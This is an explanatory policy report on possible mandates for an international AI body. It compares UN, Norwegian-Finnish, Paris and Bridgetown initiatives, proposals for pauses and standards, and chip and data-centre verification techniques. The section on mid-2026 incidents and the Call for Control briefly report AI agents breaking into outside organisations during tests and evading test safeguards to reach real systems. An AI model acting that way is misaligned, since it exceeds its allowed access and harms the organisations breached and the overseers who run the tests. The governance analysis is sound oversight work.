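# Mandates for an international AI body, from funding verification to recommending a pause

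## What an international AI body would oversee, and what exists now

An international AI body is an organisation that several governments set up to deal with dangers from artificial intelligence that no country can manage alone. Other technologies have similar bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. At the end of 2026, no international AI body had inspectors or any authority over the companies that build the most powerful systems. Governments had a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations, an agreed line of communication between the United States and China, and several political statements about what they might set up next.

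### Frontier development, and why nobody wants to slow down alone

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs a program on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers in the model until it predicts text and completes tasks well. The developer then trains the model further in particular skills, tests it, uses it internally and sells access to it. Frontier development means training and improving such models, including the AI research that AI systems now do themselves. A hospital that uses a finished model to sort X-rays is not doing frontier development, though its use may still carry risks.

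Few organisations have the chips, money and staff to build frontier AI models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in November 2026 that these models come out of a few laboratories in the United States or China. These laboratories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. An international body could therefore have nearly every country as a member and still depend on two of them for access to most of what it wanted to inspect. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the governments that host them.

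Companies and governments that could pause AI development have reasons not to do so alone. A company that stops training loses customers, staff and investors to competitors that continue. A government that stops its own companies fears losing its economic and military lead. Fortune (2026) described a long-held belief in the United States that a pause would give China the advantage. Pausing alone also barely reduces the danger, because a rival's equally powerful model still arrives.

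Some experts, according to Fortune, want a deal modeled on nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. Such a deal would help two developers who would each rather both slow down than both race, but who each think the worst outcome is to be the only one that slows. When neither can see what the other is doing, the cautious choice is to keep going, but both might slow down if each could verify that the other had. The deal would do much less for a developer that prefers winning the race to a joint slowdown. Much of the argument over an international body is about which of these descriptions fits the American and Chinese governments and their companies.

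### Instruments, mandates and powers

An instrument is the text that creates a body or gives it powers, such as a treaty, a UN resolution, a political declaration or a contract. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, while signatories that break a political declaration risk only their reputations. The mandate is the set of powers the instrument gives the body. The type of instrument does not determine how much power the body gets. States could ratify a treaty for a body that only publishes reports, and a company could sign an ordinary contract that lets an inspector into its data centre.

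Monitoring means collecting reports and other information about frontier development, without a right to check them on site. Verification means checking, by technical means or by inspection, whether a state's or company's claims about its AI work are true. If a company reports that it trained no model above a certain size in March, a body with monitoring powers files the report and may ask questions about it. A body with verification powers could compare the report with the data centre's electricity use or its chip records, or send inspectors.

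A pause is a temporary stop to specified frontier development, with stated conditions for ending it. It need not affect products already on sale. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch", which is a different power. She wanted a country that buys AI services to be able to cut off its own access in an emergency. That would stop the use of a model in Barbados but not its development in California.

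A body can formally recommend a pause without requiring it, or it can order one, which creates a legal duty to comply. National governments can already give orders. In mid-2026, as Fortune reported, Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Both measures concerned access to finished models and did not stop the training of new ones.

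### The incidents of mid-2026

Several AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during the summer of 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. Because these break-ins happened during developers' tests, rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered them. Gill told Goldberg that such incidents were the reason for the UN's special summit in November, and noted that 135 countries had raised AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

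### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN began its own work before these incidents. In 2024, all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general commitment to cooperate on AI and other digital matters. Stokel-Walker recounts that in August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it.

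The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. The Panel presented its first report around the time of that meeting, followed by a thematic brief on 21 September and a second brief, about building AI capacity, on 22 November. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

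The strength of this arrangement is its breadth, since no other forum includes so many countries. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN use that reach for problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. The two bodies' powers are modest, with a mandate to inform and to host discussions but not yet to make rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure their creation, expected the UN's role to change little in the short run. Member states cannot review the Panel and the Dialogue until 2027 or 2028, and Oweke thought the review might let them start work on norms and principles.

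### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland proposed something closer to a regulator. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories cite AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They then make three requests:

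- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

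A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, that a developer or evaluator can test for. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests a stronger role than the proposal's wording supports. IAEA inspectors do the checking themselves, whereas an institution that "enables" verification might only fund methods or arrange access for others.

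Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch. The states were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres endorsed the request for an institution on the day of the launch, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports.

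The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it creates no agency, specifies no technical thresholds and requires no testing, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list of names. The absence of the United States and China matters most, since the proposed institution would have to verify work done mainly in those two countries.

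### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Those two governments made a separate arrangement a few days later, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. The White House announced on 25 September that the two sides would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which some have likened to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

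The channel includes the right governments but has little substance. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House described talks and a line for messages, but no secretariat, standards or way for either side to verify what the other says. Such a channel can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it cannot assure either government that the other has slowed down.

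### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, and obtained a declaration that both governments and companies signed. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists as signatories the leaders of France, the United Kingdom, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

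Other counts do not match the Dutch list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November, the tenth being the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The latest figures, which Macron gave on 23 November, are 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list had also signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call at its launch. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris text by 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

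The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also promise to share information about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use. The declaration gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples.

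That last promise reaches further into frontier development than the requests to companies in the Norwegian and Finnish Call, where testing comes before deployment. But the developer controls the switch, and the declaration contains no shared risk limit at which a company would have to use it. Stanciuc noted this gap, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities". On an international body, the signatories go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", specifically for incident reporting.

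### The Bridgetown summit and the request for a framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and planned no negotiated outcome. At its close, Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The measures he listed were shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and establish credible, independent oversight.

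Three days earlier, Gill had said of the plan, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, with comparable evaluations and a common vocabulary. Many have little to build on; Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. It places few demands on the frontier laboratories.

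Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to lead work on the framework for most of the year he allowed for it. The second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and a Swiss-hosted AI summit in June both fall within that period.

### No body with the power to recommend a pause

None of these texts creates a body that could examine the evidence about frontier development and formally ask for a pause.

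| Text | Date | Backing | What it sets up | Closest provision to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | An expert panel and a forum | None |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Nothing yet; states are to explore an institution | Convening states at capability thresholds |
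| US–China arrangement | 25 September 2026 | United States and China | Talks and a channel for incidents | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | A promised framework for cooperation and a public repository | Developers' power to halt their own models |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | 23 November 2026 | Issued by the summit | Nothing; an appeal for investment | None |

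The Norwegian and Finnish proposal comes nearest to a power to recommend a pause. If states built the institution it describes and a model then crossed a threshold, the assembled governments could presumably agree to ask developers to stop. The signatories left open who would determine whether a model had crossed the threshold, what the governments could decide, and what vote they would need. Negotiators might add a similar power to Guterres's framework, but the elements he listed do not include one.

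The UN General Assembly could already recommend a pause. The UN Charter lets it make recommendations on almost any matter within the organisation's scope, and member states can introduce a resolution whenever they like, as Oweke told Stokel-Walker. But no measurement or incident obliges the Assembly to consider a pause. A government would have to propose one and win the vote, and the request would then go to companies whose most important host country, the United States, is sceptical of the UN. Oweke called persuading Washington to invest in the organisation "an extremely uphill task".

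## The range of mandates, from a research fund to a pause recommendation

An international AI body could fund research into verification, monitor frontier development, set standards, inspect, convene states, and recommend a pause. Negotiators would combine some of these powers with a voting rule, a source of funding and a legal form, and offer them to governments as a single package. A drafter can grant each power in one sentence, but the body also needs staff, information and cooperation from states to use it.

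| Power | Model clause | What the body needs first | What a state gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund verification research | "The Body may award grants for research into methods of verifying claims about frontier development." | Money, and reviewers who can judge proposals | Its contribution to the fund | Low to moderate; members set the amount |
| Monitor | "Each Party shall report to the Body every three months on all training runs above the threshold in Annex A." | A threshold, a common reporting form, secure storage and analysts | Some secrecy about its companies' work | Moderate, mostly for companies and national regulators |
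| Set standards | "The Body shall adopt minimum safety standards for frontier development, which each Party shall write into its national law within twelve months." | Technical committees, a rule for adopting drafts, and regulators in the member states | Some freedom to write its own rules | Low for the body, high for states that have to build a regulator |
| Inspect | "The Body's inspectors may enter any declared data centre on 24 hours' notice to check a Party's reports." | Trained inspectors, a list of sites, working verification methods and secrecy rules | Sole control over who enters sensitive sites | High and permanent |
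| Convene states | "The Director shall call a meeting of the Parties within seven days of learning that a model has crossed a threshold in Annex B." | A small secretariat, contacts in each government, and a way to learn about the crossing | Some control over when it has to discuss a model | Low |
| Recommend a pause | "The Council may recommend that Parties and developers pause specified frontier development until they meet stated conditions." | A decision rule, and evidence that governments trust | No legal freedom, though it may face public pressure to comply | Low for the body, very high for developers that comply |

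In legal drafting, "may" gives permission and "shall" creates a duty. A body that "may" award grants can turn down every application, but a director who "shall" call a meeting must do so even if a powerful member would rather not discuss the model.

The body's own budget is a poor guide to the total cost of a power. A committee with a small staff can write a standard, but every member state then needs a regulator that understands frontier models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the international body could monitor companies on behalf of states that lack this capacity.

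### Which powers depend on which

A body does not have to acquire the six powers in order. It can fund verification research without collecting reports from developers. The UN General Assembly, which has no inspectors, could recommend a pause.

Inspection depends more on the other powers than any of them does. Inspectors need a list of sites, which comes from monitoring, and a rule to check each site against, which comes from a standard. They also need methods for telling what a chip is doing, which researchers have not yet perfected. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives each state 120 days to find its large clusters of AI chips, move them into declared facilities and send the body a register of them.

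Monitoring depends on standards. Developers measure the size of a training run by its "compute", the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that the chips perform. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that experts disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to add the later training and use of the model. If one state reports the smaller figure and another reports the larger, the two reports aren't comparable, so even a body that only collects information has to adopt a counting rule.

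To convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, an international body needs a definition of the threshold and a way to learn that a model has crossed it. Without these, states meet only when a government chooses to warn the others.

A body can recommend a pause using evidence gathered by others, such as published incident reports or tests by national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate models. But a recommendation doesn't assure developers that their rivals have stopped, so those willing to slow down only if their rivals do would probably ignore it. It could still persuade a developer that was willing to stop alone, or governments that could monitor each other without the body's help.

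A package that lacks a power fails if nobody outside the body does the missing job. Under START I, which the United States signed with the Soviet Union in 1991, the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals without an international inspectorate. Scher and colleagues recount that the two countries verified each other's compliance and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, cannot ban an airline, but national regulators can. Negotiators can test a package by writing down who would perform each task, inside the body or elsewhere. A package of standards and inspections fails this test if no national regulator will act on what the inspectors find. A package that pairs a pause recommendation with voluntary reports fails if the developers are rivals and their governments cannot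 see into each other's data centres.

### How a standard becomes a national rule

A standard is an agreed written rule for tasks such as testing a model for hacking ability or protecting its files from theft. Experts draft it, an organisation adopts it, and states make it binding through their own laws.

Some AI standards already come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose catalogue of over 24,500 standards covers everything from food to machinery. ISO drafts the AI ones through a joint committee with its counterpart for electrical technology. Each country has one member in ISO, usually its national standards body. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Kristina Fort's suggestions that the safety institutes could advise their countries' ISO members or write standards themselves. She expects the institutes to work faster alone, though other countries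 may regard the resulting standards as less legitimate.

AI companies know the most about frontier models and also have the most to gain from weak rules. ICAO lets industry experts into its technical panels. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so that timber companies cannot outvote everyone else. An AI body could do both by including company engineers in the committee that drafts its rules and having a balanced assembly approve them.

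Drafters must also decide which subjects are ready for a standard. Scholefield and colleagues consider audits of information security and company governance the most mature, because nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use them. Tests of the models themselves are less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A standard can still require a developer to run particular tests and publish the results, as long as passing them does not count as proof of safety.

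Numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but researchers disagree widely about where to set them. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, a 10,000-fold range. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train GPT-4. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, and the highest would have exempted any model trained with much less compute than GPT-4. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. One proposal has states review the threshold at least annually, and other researchers would revise it as often as every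 couple of months.

Choosing who adopts a standard involves a trade-off between speed and acceptance. Trager and colleagues note that private organisations can move quickly, while the decisions of intergovernmental ones carry more legitimacy. Their example of a private organisation is ICANN, the non-profit that administers internet addresses. It does its job well, but many states complain that they have too little say in it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that international standard-setting is usually slow and suggest that a governance body work with faster expert groups. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

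Aviation shows how a standard adopted by an international body can reach companies without the body having to give them orders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, and each member state applies them to its own airlines through a national regulator. ICAO then audits the regulators and publishes how far each state complies. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum, and the European Union has a similar rule.

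Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits states, and ports elsewhere can turn away or detain ships from a state that fails. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also checks whether national authorities enforce their laws. An AI body would need to check this too, since a government can copy a standard into law and never enforce it.

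Trager and colleagues apply this model to AI. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify states. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states. A state might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. International sanctions often fail because each state hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this scheme, a state that declined to impose the bans would risk facing them itself.

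A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues offers some evidence for the proposal. It found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But the pressure would fall mainly on small and medium-sized economies. A ban on goods that use American or Chinese AI would badly hurt the countries imposing it, so the US or China could refuse certification and expect many countries to keep trading with it.

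Standards also need a way for countries to accept each other's tests. A safety institute may have full access only to models developed in its own country, because the most revealing tests require security clearance and access to the model's inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that institutes will have to recognise each other's results. There is a precedent in electrical equipment, where testing bodies review one another's work and countries are forbidden to repeat a test that another member has already done.

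### The main proposals compared

Ho and colleagues divide the work among four institutions. A commission would assess the evidence, much as the UN's new scientific panel does. A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A public–private partnership would spread access to AI, and a safety project would give researchers computing power and advanced models. Like the UN's climate panel, the commission might inform policy without prescribing it. That would help protect its scientists from political pressure but make the commission a poor choice for recommending a pause.

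Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set standards, monitor and inspect, promote safe development, and help members share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would deny large quantities of the best chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield's agency would examine companies and data centres, whereas the body that Trager and colleagues describe would mainly examine states. He treats this as a difference of degree, because one body could examine both.

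Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed models for AI institutions in 2023. In later work, which Scholefield and colleagues summarise, they recommended a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in afterwards through more specific agreements called protocols. They want the convention to include an institution and its verification methods from the start, but most other powers would depend on the protocols.

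Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it, civilian or military, during training. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed recommendations leave enforcement to governments. The same arrangement could work in a weaker agreement, where the institutes' finding would lead only to a recommendation.

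The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, goes furthest. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body could order a pause to any of these runs. States would also restrict research into better algorithms. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack facilities that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

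A dash in the table means that a proposal does not make the power one of the body's main functions.

| Proposal | Fund research | Monitor | Set standards | Inspect | Convene states | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Safety research, in a separate project | Possibly | Yes | Only in a more intrusive version | — | — |
| Trager and colleagues | — | Audits of states | Yes | Of companies, as an optional service | — | — |
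| Maas and Villalobos | Coordination of research | Methods fixed at the start | Through protocols | Depends on the protocols | To agree protocols | Depends on the protocols |
| Belfield | Promotion of research | In the fourth of five phases | Yes | Trials in the fifth phase | Builds on the AI summits | — |
| Scholefield and colleagues | — | Reports from cloud companies | Safety institutes set the threshold | Yes | — | Binding on states after a finding of unacceptable risk |
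| Scher and colleagues | Tools for monitoring chips | Yes | Binding limits and a list of permitted methods | Yes, some within 24 hours | A council led by the United States and China | Standing ban, plus orders to pause permitted runs |

None of these proposals explicitly gives its body the power to recommend a pause. Three give their bodies no say over pauses, and two make a pause compulsory. Negotiators who want a body that can recommend a pause but leaves the final decision to governments and developers would have to write that clause themselves, though they could borrow Scholefield and colleagues' method for identifying unacceptable risk.

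### Legal form

A UN General Assembly resolution is the quickest way to set up a body with wide membership, because no parliament has to ratify it. The Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue this way. A resolution could also set up a research fund, a system of voluntary reports, or a council that recommends pauses, but it could not force a state to admit inspectors.

A treaty can create that duty for the states that ratify it, but negotiations may take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START I. Drafters can shorten the main text by leaving details to other agreements. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for example, leaves the specifics of inspection to agreements between the IAEA and each country. Separate agreements can also cover places that cannot easily join a treaty. Taiwan,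 which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

A framework convention lets states make general commitments first and settle the difficult details later. The UN's climate convention works this way, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI might too. Scholefield and colleagues call the latter the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Maas and Villalobos favour the form because separate treaties on every AI problem could leave a patchwork of conflicting rules. They accept that a convention might be too vague, and recommend that it list the intended protocols and set a timetable for negotiating each one.

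A small club of like-minded states can move faster than the whole UN. Ho and colleagues think one could be useful when a risk is urgent, but warn that countries left out at first may be harder to enlist later. Trager and colleagues think a club could help wider negotiations, since holdouts would know that others were ready to go ahead without them. Belfield expects that an agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, American chip controls and fears of espionage. Such a club could share test results and agree on standards, but it could not assure American developers that Chinese developers had also paused.

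A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, and the two governments could choose how to verify it themselves. Scholefield and colleagues note that some campaigners see bilateral treaties as more achievable in the near future. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only these two countries halted development, the next developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. A bilateral agreement would also give other countries no say, including those the UN has only just brought into the discussion.

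Some researchers think all of this is too ambitious. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues describe, expect short-term progress to come from declarations and non-binding agreements among overlapping groups of states. Events so far support this view. In 2023, Trager and colleagues called for governments to agree on the structure of an international organisation within six months of a summit. At the end of 2026, governments had made several declarations but were still only exploring an institution.

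### Adding powers later

Negotiators can start with a few powers and include a way to add others in the original agreement. One way is an opt-in protocol, an addition that each state can accept or decline separately from the main agreement. States banned blinding laser weapons through a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons. Willing countries can go ahead without reluctant ones, but the countries that matter most may never join. An AI protocol could address this with a condition such as "This Protocol enters into force when both the United States and China have ratified it." Neither country would then be bound without the other, though either could block the protocol forever by not ratifying it.

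Review conferences oblige states to meet at set times and consider whether an agreement is working. Parties to the NPT hold one every five years. They have never amended the treaty, but they have agreed by consensus to adapt how it works. Scher and colleagues propose a three-year interval because AI changes quickly. The review of the UN panel and Global Dialogue in 2027 or 2028 offers a similar opportunity, but member states will have to agree on any new power.

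States can make routine updates easier by putting technical details in an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes than for amendments. An AI agreement could use such a procedure to revise a compute threshold. Drafters should state that the procedure cannot add new powers. Otherwise, governments may refuse even a modest agreement for fear that officials will later turn a reporting duty into a right of inspection.

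Expiry dates can make an experiment easier to accept. A state that distrusts inspections might agree to them for three years, knowing they would end unless it chose to renew them. The NPT entered into force in 1970 for an initial period of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. But with an expiry date, a useful power can lapse because governments are busy or one of them demands a concession for its vote. Scher and colleagues avoid this by giving their agreement unlimited duration. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over.

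A drafter can also reverse the default, for example by having inspections begin three years after the agreement enters into force unless two-thirds of the parties vote against them. Supporters of inspection would then no longer have to win a new negotiation. Opponents would recognise this and might object more strongly to the first text.

### The case for starting small

Belfield bases his case for gradual growth on the IAEA. Its earliest safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. States settled on its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding, and the agency now has 178 member countries. Belfield expects AI institutions to create similar pressure to close loopholes and stop some states from undercutting others. Scher and colleagues, who propose a full ban, also include a staged route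 to it, which could begin with a joint US–Chinese declaration that, among other things, rules out being the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, is a counterexample. Its regular review conferences have produced only non-binding confidence-building measures. In the 1990s, governments tried to negotiate a verification protocol, but the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, and the effort failed. The convention still has no inspectorate. AI companies also have trade secrets and could make the same argument.

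Several differences may explain why the nuclear arrangement grew and the biological one did not. The IAEA had its own staff and could offer members help with nuclear energy. From 1970, the NPT also gave states a reason to accept IAEA safeguards, because it restricted exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries without them. The biological convention had no comparable agency or trade rule. A reactor is also much easier to find than a small laboratory. Frontier AI development currently resembles the nuclear case in this respect, because it needs enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers.

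Two examples cannot show how often weak bodies become strong, and the IAEA is a familiar example partly because it succeeded. But the comparison suggests that a small body needs permanent staff, something to offer its members, and a disadvantage to staying outside if it is to grow.

An AI body may also have far less time than the IAEA had. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 between two review conferences three years apart. Developers could then do dangerous work in much smaller data centres that inspectors would struggle to find. This makes a gradual start risky if the later stages have no dates. A research fund would be a more promising first step if its founding text also required states to report their large chip clusters and to vote by a fixed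 date on whether to use the fund's results for inspections.

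## Funding research into verification

A verification research fund would pay scientists and engineers to find ways for one country to check another's claims about frontier AI development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared goal, because the institutions that manage the resources tell members how they are used. States cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computing done inside data centres, but the researchers think five years of serious effort could make that possible. The fund would pay for part of that effort.

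### What a verifier has to check

Suppose a government reports that one of its companies trained a single large model in March, and that the model passed a safety test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into four parts: confirming that the company trained the model as described, that the model passes the test, that the declared data centres did no other large job that month, and that the country has no hidden data centres. Few techniques help with all four. For example, an electricity meter can show that a data centre was busy, but not which model it was training.

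In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the maturity of 20 hardware techniques on a four-point scale. Deployable techniques work today, near-term ones need engineering but no new science, others need research because nobody has a working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to a product. The techniques a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. In the table, the ratings for network taps and whistleblowing reflect Baker and colleagues' assessment, and the rest are Ansari's.

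| Technique | Claim it can help confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many advanced chips a state has, and who holds them | Near-term |
| Location check by signal timing | A chip is roughly where its owner says it is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| Power readings and cloud records | A site is running large jobs | Deployable where the operator cooperates |
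| Physical inspection | The declared chips are on site | Deployable, if the state grants access |
| Network taps and repeated computation | The chips did the declared work and nothing else | Needs research |
| Confidential computing | Approved code ran on a secret model | Needs research for large training runs |
| Protected whistleblowing | Any of these, and the absence of hidden sites | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

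### Finding and counting the chips

A chip registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and records its owners from manufacture to disposal. Fewer than two dozen plants made such chips in 2023, so a registry could start by recording chips at those plants. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a registry more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

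To check a chip's location, a server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Research that Ansari cites estimated that a system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But anyone who extracts the secret key can make another device answer in the chip's place, so a fund would need to pay for better ways to protect the key.

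A registry could tolerate small losses to smuggling. In October 2026, researchers writing in Mint (*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*) estimated that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips, for months or years, to train models significantly larger than today's best. They also proposed that factories stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Scher and Thiergart worry more about small sites, since several with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. A treaty therefore could not safely exempt every small data centre.

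### Monitoring data centres

Large training runs use a lot of electricity for a long time. Training BLOOM, an early open model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can show similar power use, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

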